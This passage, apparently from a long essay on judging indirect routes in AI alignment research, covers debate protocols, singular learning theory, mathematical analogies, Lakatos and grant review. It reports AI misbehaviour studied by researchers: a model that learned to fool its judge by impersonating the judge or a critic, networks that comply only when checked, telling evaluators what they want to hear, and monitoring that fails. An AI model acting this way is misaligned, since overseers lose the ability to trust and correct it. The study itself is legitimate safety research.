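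To see how much such a game could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H. Alice can win a debate about the question q exactly if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1,$$

meaning that she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, until H decides for her. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind capture all of PSPACE. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that this result, unlike IP = PSPACE, remains true with an oracle.

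Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to 1,024. The correct count is 172. If Alice claims 173, she also has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes only 100 rounds.

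Irving and colleagues called these results analogies. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they considered an empirical question. In their experiment, two agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and a small classifier judged the debate after seeing only a few pixels. With 6 pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The setup favoured debate because the agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them.

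### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate about primes, Bob knows which half contains the false count. Debates that Beth Barnes reported in 2020 showed that a debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error, which is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number x that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime. Alice claims that it is, divides the numbers between 1 and x into q intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about some interval, but to find out which, he would have to factor x, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that. If he guesses, his chance of following the error through d rounds is about 1/q^d.

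Alice can lie here with almost no effort, and refuting her is practically impossible. The 2018 theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol, avoids the problem by removing the repeated splitting. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

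People do not always give the same answer, so a second theorem allows human judgements to vary at random. It assumes that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The protocol then needs about K² judgements. This substantially reduces the number of judgements only if K is much smaller than √T, and K can be as large as T.

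The main limitation is that there must be a complete argument that people could check given enough time, and the AI system has to write all of it down. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every part of the code works.

### Prover–estimator debate

The 2025 protocol brings back the splitting but changes Bob's task. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She gains points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and a human judges the last round. In the factoring example, Bob can give each interval a probability of about 1/q that it contains a factor. Alice does not know where the factors are either, so she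 cannot exploit his uncertainty.

Bob could also use this strategy against a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The theorem therefore assumes that the argument is *stable*. A division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose Alice argues that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one error is enough, so ρ = 50.

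For a debate that splits claims d times, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^{d+1}, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob, using only moderately more computation than hers, that keeps her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

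where Bob can make η smaller by computing more. Lying therefore lowers her payoff. The second bound doesn't require stability, so if that assumption fails, the protocol rejects some sound arguments but still gives Alice no reason to lie. Mathematical proofs would suffer most, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters prove those parts in Lean.

The weak point is Bob's strategy, which the proof constructs by gradient descent. Every step of that calculation needs the correct answers, so nobody could carry it out. The theorem therefore guarantees that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it used a faulty definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects this.

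*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument. If she falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support her, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. With 99 subclaims per claim and three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but Bob follows a lie to the bottom in about one in 4³ = 64 debates. Under this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does, whereas the earlier theorem held only on average.

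Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol treating human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries. To do much better, researchers would have to use some structure in how people judge.

Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them honest. They give protocols that use a single prover. One of these works if the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change, and Li and colleagues show that this stability condition is a special case of their own. Quite different protocols need nearly the same condition, which suggests that the need for stability is a real limit on what fallible judges can check.

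### Debate experiments in 2026

None of these theorems guarantees that an honest debater can win before a real judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. When the same model also learned to criticize its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers.

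The accuracy gain is small. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because on tasks without known answers developers could not tell when to stop training. This result required a word limit on the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but it learned slowly. This is direct evidence against the claim that lies are easy to refute, at least with a judge this weak. The experiment used plain critiques, so it did not test the prover–estimator theorem.

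Other experiments help explain when debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used code and logic puzzles to compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single model defends its answer. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts. Kenton and colleagues report that a critic improved accuracy in that experiment but that optimizing the critic added little.

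In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%. AI judges showed no consistent gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Developers would probably want AI judges for most of the training, because human time is expensive.

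### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory begins with a different kind of theorem, about how a Bayesian learner weighs simplicity against accuracy. Such a learner does not settle on one setting w of a model's parameters. It starts from a prior distribution φ(w) and gives more weight to settings that fit the data. If Lₙ(w) is the average loss on n examples, the *free energy* is

$$F_n=-\log\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

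and a lower value means that the model accounts for the data better. Classical statistics covers *regular* models. As *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) defines them, these have a single best setting, from which the expected loss curves upwards in every direction. Their free energy is roughly n times the lowest loss plus (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters. The second term acts as a penalty for complexity.

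Neural networks are not regular, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Watanabe proved that in general

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n,$$

where w₀ is a best setting. The *learning coefficient* λ replaces d/2 and is never larger. The multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction.

Both numbers describe how quickly the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as we tighten the standard. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε it is proportional to

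$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

Take two losses with two parameters each, both between −1 and 1. For w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε. So λ = 1, which is half the number of parameters. For w₁²w₂², they form a cross around the two axes, with area

$$4\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right),$$

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the cross about 0.22. The second loss belongs to a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always 0. If one weight is zero, the other can take any value. With a million examples, the complexity penalty is about 13.8 for the first loss and only 4.3 for the second.

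The losses of real models have more complicated shapes, and Watanabe needed algebraic geometry to handle them. Heisuke Hironaka had proved in 1964 that a suitable change of coordinates can turn any such loss locally into a product of powers. Each coordinate u in the product contributes a factor u²ᵏ to the loss and a factor |u|ʰ to the scaling of volume, which together give the exponent (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these exponents is λ. For example, setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²) and scales area by |u|. The exponent is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

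### Measuring a network during training

To study one trained network, researchers need a version of λ for the region around its weights w*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), by Edmund Lau and colleagues, defines it by measuring volume only in that region. Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions, so they let the weights wander at random near w*, with a pull towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average:

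$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=\frac{n}{\log n}\Bigl(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\Bigr).$$

Each direction in which the loss curves upwards normally adds 1/2 to the estimate, while a flat direction adds nothing because the weights can move along it without raising the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that smooth changes of coordinates leave the true local coefficient unchanged, so it does not depend on how engineers write down the network. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the method gave accurate values for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the exact answer is known.

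Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate while training a small two-layer language model, and divided the training into stages based on where the estimate plateaued. The stages matched changes they could also observe in the model's behaviour and internal structure. The model first learned which tokens often follow each other, then longer phrases, and later developed attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

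Watanabe's formula suggests why learning might happen in stages. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another, but a coefficient lower by 10. The Bayesian learner favors the simpler solution while 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which is up to about 9,100 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one.

### From Bayesian learning to alignment

Two networks can fit the training data equally well and still work differently inside. One might follow its developers' intentions, while the other does so only when its inputs suggest that someone will check. *Patterning* (2026) explains that the local learning coefficient determines which of several solutions with equal loss a Bayesian learner favours. If developers knew how training data affect this choice, they could select data that lead to the solution they want. The paper calls this the reverse of interpretability and uses *susceptibilities*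 to connect the data to a network's internal structure.

But the solution that is simpler by this formula isn't necessarily the aligned one. Telling evaluators what they want to hear could well have a lower coefficient than being honest. To use singular learning theory for this purpose, developers would have to know which structures correspond to good intentions, and the theory does not provide that knowledge.

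The agenda's most important assumption is that gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner compares all regions of the parameter space by volume and fit, however far apart they are, whereas gradient descent follows one path and may never reach the region that ranks highest by the formula. Watanabe's formula also describes what happens as the number of examples grows, but Hoogland and colleagues observed stages as the number of training steps grew. Finally, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines the local coefficient at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one.

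In November 2026, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defended the extension to gradient descent. It treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as if it were a separate Bayesian model, and cites six studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that this perspective helps explain trained networks. Those studies support using the coefficient as a measuring instrument, but do not establish that gradient descent selects between distant solutions as a Bayesian learner would. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes gradient descent as diffusion through a fractal landscape, so which solution it finds also depends on which regions it can easily reach. If this effect is large, researchers could still use the coefficient to detect when a network's structure changes, but not to predict which of two solutions training will produce.

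## What the cases show about judging an indirect route early

Debate and singular learning theory have neither succeeded nor failed yet. Every mathematical route was once in the same position, and people had to decide whether to work on it without knowing whether it would succeed. Their general impressions were often wrong. Over the decades, Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is 2, although he saw no strong argument for it, and ω turned out to be 9/4. One week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

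Particular facts were a better guide. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before that proof appeared asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. AI had already proved that all the nontrivial zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line.

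### Five signs an observer can check

Checking whether a route has a proved transfer theorem is fairly easy, but one also has to check what result the theorem would give. Williams's original theorem leads to lower bounds for NEXP, so even a perfect algorithm would not yield a proof of P ≠ NP through it.

Partial results count in favor of an indirect route only if the route produced them. For example, the 2004 quadratic lower bound on the size of a determinant that expresses the permanent does not count for geometric complexity theory (GCT), because it was proved using second derivatives. *An $n^2\log\log n$ Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division* (2026) cites a cubic bound by OpenAI, dated two months before the proofs that VP ≠ VNP.

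An observer can also ask whether the distant field has tools that the target's own field lacks. An analogy is sometimes enough to show this. In a thesis on how scientists choose hypotheses to pursue, Nyrup argues that some analogies justify pursuing an idea because they bring a well-understood framework into a new domain. But analogies have gaps. One of the three texts on Weil's Rosetta stone was about Riemann surfaces, and *The Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the hypothesis has no analogue there.

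The fourth sign is an intermediate conjecture that has survived serious attempts to refute it. Age alone is weak evidence, since the Exponential Time Hypothesis lasted from 1999 to 2026 before AI systems refuted it. Modularity had better support, because mathematicians had checked it on many individual curves, any of which could have been a counterexample.

Finally, outsiders may use the theory for their own problems. Modular elliptic curves had passed this test by 1986, when Benedict Gross and Don Zagier used one to complete Dorian Goldfeld's solution of a problem of Gauss's about class numbers. Such uses can now appear quickly. Zhou cites ten papers that extended or simplified OpenAI's upper bounds for ω within weeks. Zhou also used the geometry behind the November lower bound to answer an old question of Strassen's about multiplying rectangular matrices.

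How much a sign should change an observer's mind depends on how often it appears in routes that fail:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{failure})}.$$

Suppose a route has a 10% chance of success, and a sign is twice as common among successes as among failures. Seeing the sign raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a chance of about 18%. Nobody has counted the failed routes, so nobody can calculate how much more common a sign really is among successes. The cases can show only that a sign is fallible and how it fails.

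### What the signs showed at the time

The table below is for someone deciding at a fixed date whether to work on a route for the next twenty years, or until December 2026 if that is sooner. Bold entries would have misled that person. Function fields have two rows because the theory had two possible targets in 1970.

| Route and target | Transfer theorem | Partial returns | New tools | Intermediate conjecture | Outside uses | What happened |
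|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity, end of 1986, for Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | **None** | Some | Well tested | Yes | The route succeeded in 1994 |
| Langlands program, 1975, for the Hasse–Weil conjecture | Yes | **Mostly older than the program** | Yes | Hardly tested beyond 2 × 2 matrices | **Few** | Nearly all later progress came this way, but the general conjecture is open |
| Function fields, 1970, for the last Weil conjecture | **Yes, from the standard conjectures** | Yes, from étale cohomology | Yes | **Not refuted** | Yes | Deligne reached the target in 1974 without the standard conjectures |
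| Function fields, 1970, for the original Riemann hypothesis | None | None | **Yes** | None | **Yes** | No proof until 2026 |
| Williams's method, 2011, for P ≠ NP | Only for NEXP | **Yes** | For weak circuits | Plausible | Few | Many lower bounds, but the target is open |
| GCT, 2008, for VP ≠ VNP | **Yes** | None from the route | **Yes** | Hardly tested | Few | Others proved the target in 2026 without GCT |
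| GCT, 2016, for VP ≠ VNP | **Yes** | Only quadratic bounds | **Yes** | Two effectively refuted | **Yes** | As above |

Modularity in 1986 and GCT in 2008 both had a transfer theorem and tools from a distant field, and neither had produced any result on its target. They differed mainly in how well people had tested the intermediate conjecture. Anyone could calculate whether a particular elliptic curve seemed to be modular, but finding out whether obstructions exist for large permanents required representation theory that nobody had. This is only one pair of cases, but it suggests a conjecture that is hard to test deserves less trust, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

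A transfer theorem can draw attention to the wrong statement, as Grothendieck's did with the standard conjectures. They are still unproved, while the last Weil conjecture has several proofs. Zhang's *Weil conjectures and affine hypersurfaces* (January 2026) adds another, which reduces the general case to varieties defined by a single equation. In 1970 the partial results were a better guide than the transfer theorem, because they had come from étale cohomology, the part of the theory that Deligne kept.

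Partial results were an unreliable sign of how close a route was to its goal. Eight years before the proof, modularity had produced none on Fermat's equation. Williams's method produced one within six months, but after sixteen years it is still far from proving P ≠ NP. A partial result can also come from a method with a known limit on what it can prove, as the August 2026 result on the zeros of the zeta function did.

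A theory's uses elsewhere show that it is valuable, but not that it is getting closer to its target. By 2016 GCT had led to excellent algorithms for other problems, but its own plan was in serious trouble. The refuted conjectures were the clearest sign of that trouble in the GCT row.

For the original Riemann hypothesis, the missing transfer theorem was a fair warning. Stepanov's argument did lead to a proof, but it took 57 years, so only someone who could wait that long could have ignored the warning.

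The table also leaves out results that only insiders knew, such as Wiles's 1991 criterion. Reviewers who rely on published work will miss such results, so they should ask for unpublished ones in confidence.

### The five agendas in December 2026

Three of the five alignment agendas clearly count as indirect routes. ARC's work on heuristic arguments does because it tries to prove general statements about estimation and then apply them to dangerous behaviour. Debate and singular learning theory do because both use theorems from another field and specify what those theorems should help control in AI systems. Agent foundations is meant to be indirect, but it has no exact target for a theorem to reach. Ambitious interpretability mostly tries to understand networks directly, apart from the work on sparse models.

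| Agenda | Transfer theorem | Partial returns | New tools | Intermediate conjecture | Outside uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | None | None on real systems | Yes | Rarely exact enough to refute | Few |
| Heuristic arguments | A plan with unproved steps | Random networks and two tiny trained ones | Yes | Matching sampling, still open | Mostly in ARC's own contest |
| Ambitious interpretability | None | Yes, in audits of released models | Some, such as sparse coding | Early hopes for SAEs did badly against simple probes | Yes, in safety audits |
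| Debate | Yes, for idealized judges and players | Small gains in experiments | Yes | An early version failed and theorists repaired it | Yes, in new protocols |
| Singular learning theory | Only for Bayesian learners | Detects stages of training | Yes | Disputed for gradient descent | Some, in studies of training |

Debate has the best record on these signs, partly because theorists repaired the protocol after people found obfuscated arguments. But the theorems are about the best strategy in a game, whereas the goal is a judge who stays reliable while developers train the players.

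Singular learning theory today resembles function fields in 1970. Watanabe proved strong theorems in a related setting, but nobody has a theorem that transfers them to the setting that matters for alignment. The comparison suggests that the mathematics is good but will probably take a long time to help.

People can test ARC's matching sampling principle on small cases, such as the network with 432 parameters, using little compute. GCT lacked this advantage. However, success in these tests would support only one step of the plan.

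The signs are of little use for judging agent foundations, because without an exact target we can't count any result as a partial return or any failure as evidence against the agenda. Ambitious interpretability is better judged by the ordinary test for a direct attack, which is whether its tools beat the simplest alternative.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) gave an early account of how to assess a series of theories instead of a single one, and philosophers have argued about similar judgements since. He called such a series a *research programme*. Its theories share a core of ideas that supporters protect from refutation by changing other assumptions. In Lakatos's view, a programme is *progressive* if its new theories predict surprising facts and some of the predictions come true. A standard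 example is Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. A programme is *degenerating* if it makes no new predictions or if its predictions keep failing.

Mathematical work rarely predicts observations, but Lakatos had another test for it. He called it a degenerating problem-shift when researchers solve "no other problems but those which one has oneself created". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains how he applied this test to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. Carnap's attempts led to subproblems, which led to further subproblems. He solved many of them, so the work looked productive, but it ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

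This test fits Google DeepMind's work on the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, a problem that existed only because the team had chosen to use them. GCT is harder to classify. Lakatos accepted a change of problem if the new problem was at least as interesting as the old one, and the algorithms that came out of GCT arguably met that standard. That is a good result for a mathematician, but someone who needs the original problem solved cannot accept the exchange so easily.

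The standard objection is that Lakatos set no time limit for judging a programme. A degenerating programme can recover, as he often insisted. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, but astronomers first observed this shift in 1838, almost three centuries after he published the theory. Lakatos's own school judged one programme too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly between generations, which heredity could not explain.

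Paul Feyerabend developed the objection into a dilemma in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will lose some that would have recovered, but if they may continue for as long as they like, calling a programme "degenerating" has no consequences. Lakatos replied that his rules were for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists or funders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that leaves him with the second half of the dilemma, and the problem is still open.

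A funder can avoid part of this difficulty, because it can stop paying for a programme without claiming that the programme is irrational or finished. A funder with five years can set a limit that would make no sense for science as a whole, and others can continue the programme.

### When an idea is worth pursuing

This distinction between believing a theory and spending time on it has its own literature. *Rationally warranted promise* starts from the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between the contexts of *acceptance* and *pursuit*. In 1986 mathematicians had good reasons to accept modularity as probably true, but most of them saw little reason to try to prove it. With GCT, someone could reasonably have worked on the obstructions without being confident that they existed.

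Philosophers have proposed many criteria for deciding whether research is worth pursuing. Laudan looked at how fast a line of research solves problems. Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, ask whether a set of ideas could become coherent, and judge this by its consistency, explanatory power and how closely its parts support one another. They also require a programmatic character, roughly a plan for developing the ideas further. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, considers what we could learn from an experiment, how likely it is to succeed and whether it is feasible.

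Laudan's criterion favours programmes that are already doing well. Thomas Nickles objects, in a passage quoted in *What Should We Do in Science?*, that promise for future innovation, not past record, justifies the next piece of work. The modularity route to Fermat had no record in 1986, which supports him. But supporters of any theory can claim it has promise, and the claim is useful only if they also say what they expect to achieve next, so that others can check whether they achieve it.

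Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, reduce the different notions of rational pursuit to one pattern, in which it is rational for Y to pursue X exactly when pursuing it serves a set of goals Z. The answer can therefore differ between people with different goals. A number theorist in 1986 could value modularity for its own sake and treat Fermat's Last Theorem as a bonus. Someone who cared only about Fermat's Last Theorem would have needed much more confidence in the route to pursue it. Many alignment researchers are in the second position, because a beautiful theory that arrives after dangerous systems will not have served their goal.

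### What reviewers can predict

In practice, funders mostly rely on expert judgment. The largest studies of how well experts predict results use research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels score each proposal before anyone does the work. Li and Agha followed more than 130,000 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents, even after they controlled for the investigator's record and institution. Clancy points out in *What does peer review know?* that all these projects were funded, so the difference does not come from funding some and rejecting others.

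Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the range in which panels now make most of their real choices. Within that range, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant with above-median citations was paired with one with below-median citations, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. The two studies are compatible, because reviewers can distinguish strong proposals from weak ones but are poor at ranking the strong ones.

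Reviewers also seem to mark down unfamiliar ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. In an earlier version of the study, Boudreau and colleagues found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this penalty.

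Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 NIH grant cycles and asked which ones led to a renewal. They measured risk in four ways:

- whether the results were extreme, either very successful or complete failures;
- whether the work disrupted earlier research;
- whether the investigator had moved away from previous work;
- whether the topic stood out from what others in the field were studying.

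The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates between 9.5% and 24.4% lower than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. Among renewed grants, however, patents cited the risky work more often. More novel work had higher renewal rates, the opposite of what Boudreau and colleagues found for new proposals, possibly because renewal panels can already see what a novel idea has produced. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that risk caused the lower rates.

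All this evidence applies only loosely to indirect routes, because it comes mostly from biomedicine and measures citations and patents, not whether anyone solved the problem they had named. Citations would be an especially poor measure for a degenerating programme, whose members can cite one another's solutions to problems they created themselves. Still, the results suggest using reviewers to find errors and check specific claims, and giving little weight to small differences in overall enthusiasm. Open Philanthropy took a riskier approach in 2017, when it relied heavily on one very positive review in deciding to give MIRI a much bigger grant.

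### A review procedure

A funder could turn the signs into a review with fixed dates. Before the work starts, the researchers would write down:

1. The target, stated exactly enough for two outsiders to agree on whether a result reaches it, and how much of the alignment problem it covers.
2. Every step from the distant work to the target, with a label that says whether it is a theorem, a conjecture or a hope.
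3. The smallest case of the hardest unproved step that nobody can yet do, and the simplest rival method for that case.
4. A result that would make them stop.
5. Who could use the work if the route fails.

One of ARC's researchers has already published most of the second item for ARC's plan. For the third item, ARC could name its 432-parameter network, with sampling as the competing method.

After one year, reviewers should look at the hardest step first, because researchers can stay busy for a long time with the easier ones. They should ask for unpublished results and list the problems the team has solved, leaving out any that arose only within the agenda. They should also pay an outsider to spend a month trying to break the main conjecture and its definitions. This would be worthwhile even for careful work, since the definition of stability in prover–estimator debate was faulty. AI systems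 can do part of the search for flaws. Since they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the fact that a conjecture has survived human attempts alone is weaker evidence for it than it used to be.

A funder should not end funding after one year just because the work has produced no partial return. Williams had one in six months, but Wiles worked for almost five years before his turning point. If the researchers still cannot state the target or the smallest open case after one year, the funder should stop treating the agenda as an indirect route and judge it as untargeted theory.

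After three years the agenda should have made progress on its hardest step, produced a result on the target that beats the simplest rival, or both. Progress on the hardest step means turning a hope into an exact conjecture, or proving a conjecture in a case that matters. If the agenda has done neither, the main grant should end, even if outsiders use the work. Their use is a reason to find it another source of money.

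This rule would probably have stopped Wiles in 1989. Any three-year limit risks stopping work like his, but a funder can reduce that risk by keeping a few people on stopped agendas at low expense. Since reviewers are poor at ranking strong proposals, the funder could choose those people by lottery, much as Fang and colleagues suggest for ordinary grants.

The grant should end at once if someone refutes the intermediate statement or proves that the planned methods cannot establish it. The researchers could apply again with a replacement if they can already prove a case of it that matters for the target. In 2016, GCT's replacement, multiplicity obstructions, could not have met this condition.

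Alignment agendas will more often end because of an experimental result. Debate could end if honest players kept losing before competent judges, even when their arguments were stable and both sides had trained for a long time. Singular learning theory's claim to predict what training produces could end if gradient descent could reach two equally accurate solutions and regularly ended at the one with the higher learning coefficient. ARC's agenda could instead end with a proof that no mechanistic estimator can match sampling on an important class of trained networks, even with the best possible explanation of each network.

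## Should alignment researchers take indirect routes?

Fixed review dates help a funder decide when to stop supporting an indirect route, but they don't settle whether alignment researchers should start on one when time is short and work on current systems already produces results.

### The argument for indirect work

The argument rests on five premises:

1. The methods that now keep AI systems under control may stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman.
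2. If some of these methods fail, the others may well fail at the same time.
3. Developers will then have too little time to invent a replacement from scratch.
4. Researchers can do useful work on a replacement now.
5. Theories from other fields are a good place to look for one.

Christiano defends the first four in *Returning to ARC*. He expects methods to fail together because a very capable model might learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers set up the details. All attempts to shape what models learn would then fail for the same reason. Monitoring would fail once people could not recognize a malicious action even when someone pointed it out. Better detection would show that something was wrong but would not provide a way to fix it.

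On the third premise, Christiano expects that efforts to slow AI development would gain months or years rather than decades, and that emergencies would take up most people's attention. AI systems would help with research, but their conceptual work might still be optimized to look good in the short term.

The fourth premise depends on how much future systems resemble present ones. In 2016 Christiano described what he expected advanced AI to look like. He considers that a good description of AI in 2026 and expects smaller changes from here to broadly superhuman systems. MIRI was less successful because it developed much of its theory for idealized agents before deep learning took over the field. The premise is therefore more plausible for theories of trained neural networks than for theories of ideal reasoning.

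The fifth premise is the weakest, because nobody knows how often a distant theory succeeds where direct work has stalled. Christiano himself now thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding of AI systems, and only a bit should go to fundamentally new methods.

### Theories that missed their targets

Suppose mathematicians and scientists start 100 indirect routes and 5 succeed. If historians write about all 5 successes but only 3 of the failures, a reader will see a success rate of 63% instead of 5%. This is survivorship bias, and it affects any argument that starts from Fermat's Last Theorem.

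In a well-known failure, nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain how light travels through empty space by analogy with sound. Sound needs a medium, so they assumed that light has one too, the luminiferous aether, and tried to describe it with the mechanics of fluids and elastic solids. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect that the Earth's motion through the aether should have on the speed of light, and did not find it. Einstein's special relativity made the aether unnecessary in 1905. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use this episode in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* to show that a whole field can misjudge which ideas deserve its effort.

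Defenders of indirect work can answer that failed direct attacks are mostly forgotten too, such as the many attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem with elementary algebra. Survivorship bias is therefore a reason to distrust the famous examples, but not to prefer direct work.

The aether raises a more serious problem about how a field discovers its mistakes. Physicists could test the idea by experiment, get an unwelcome result and try again. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers cannot safely rely on this process, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be a dangerous system that is already in use. Direct methods carry the same risk, but researchers can test them on existing models and catch some mistakes early, which they cannot do with a theory that makes no predictions about those models.

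### Working without an exact target

Wiles knew that proving modularity would prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But alignment researchers have no agreed formal target, so they might take an indirect route, prove the intermediate statement, and still not solve the problem.

One reply is to choose a smaller target, such as ARC's problem of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But part of the difficulty then lies in building a detector that correctly identifies catastrophes.

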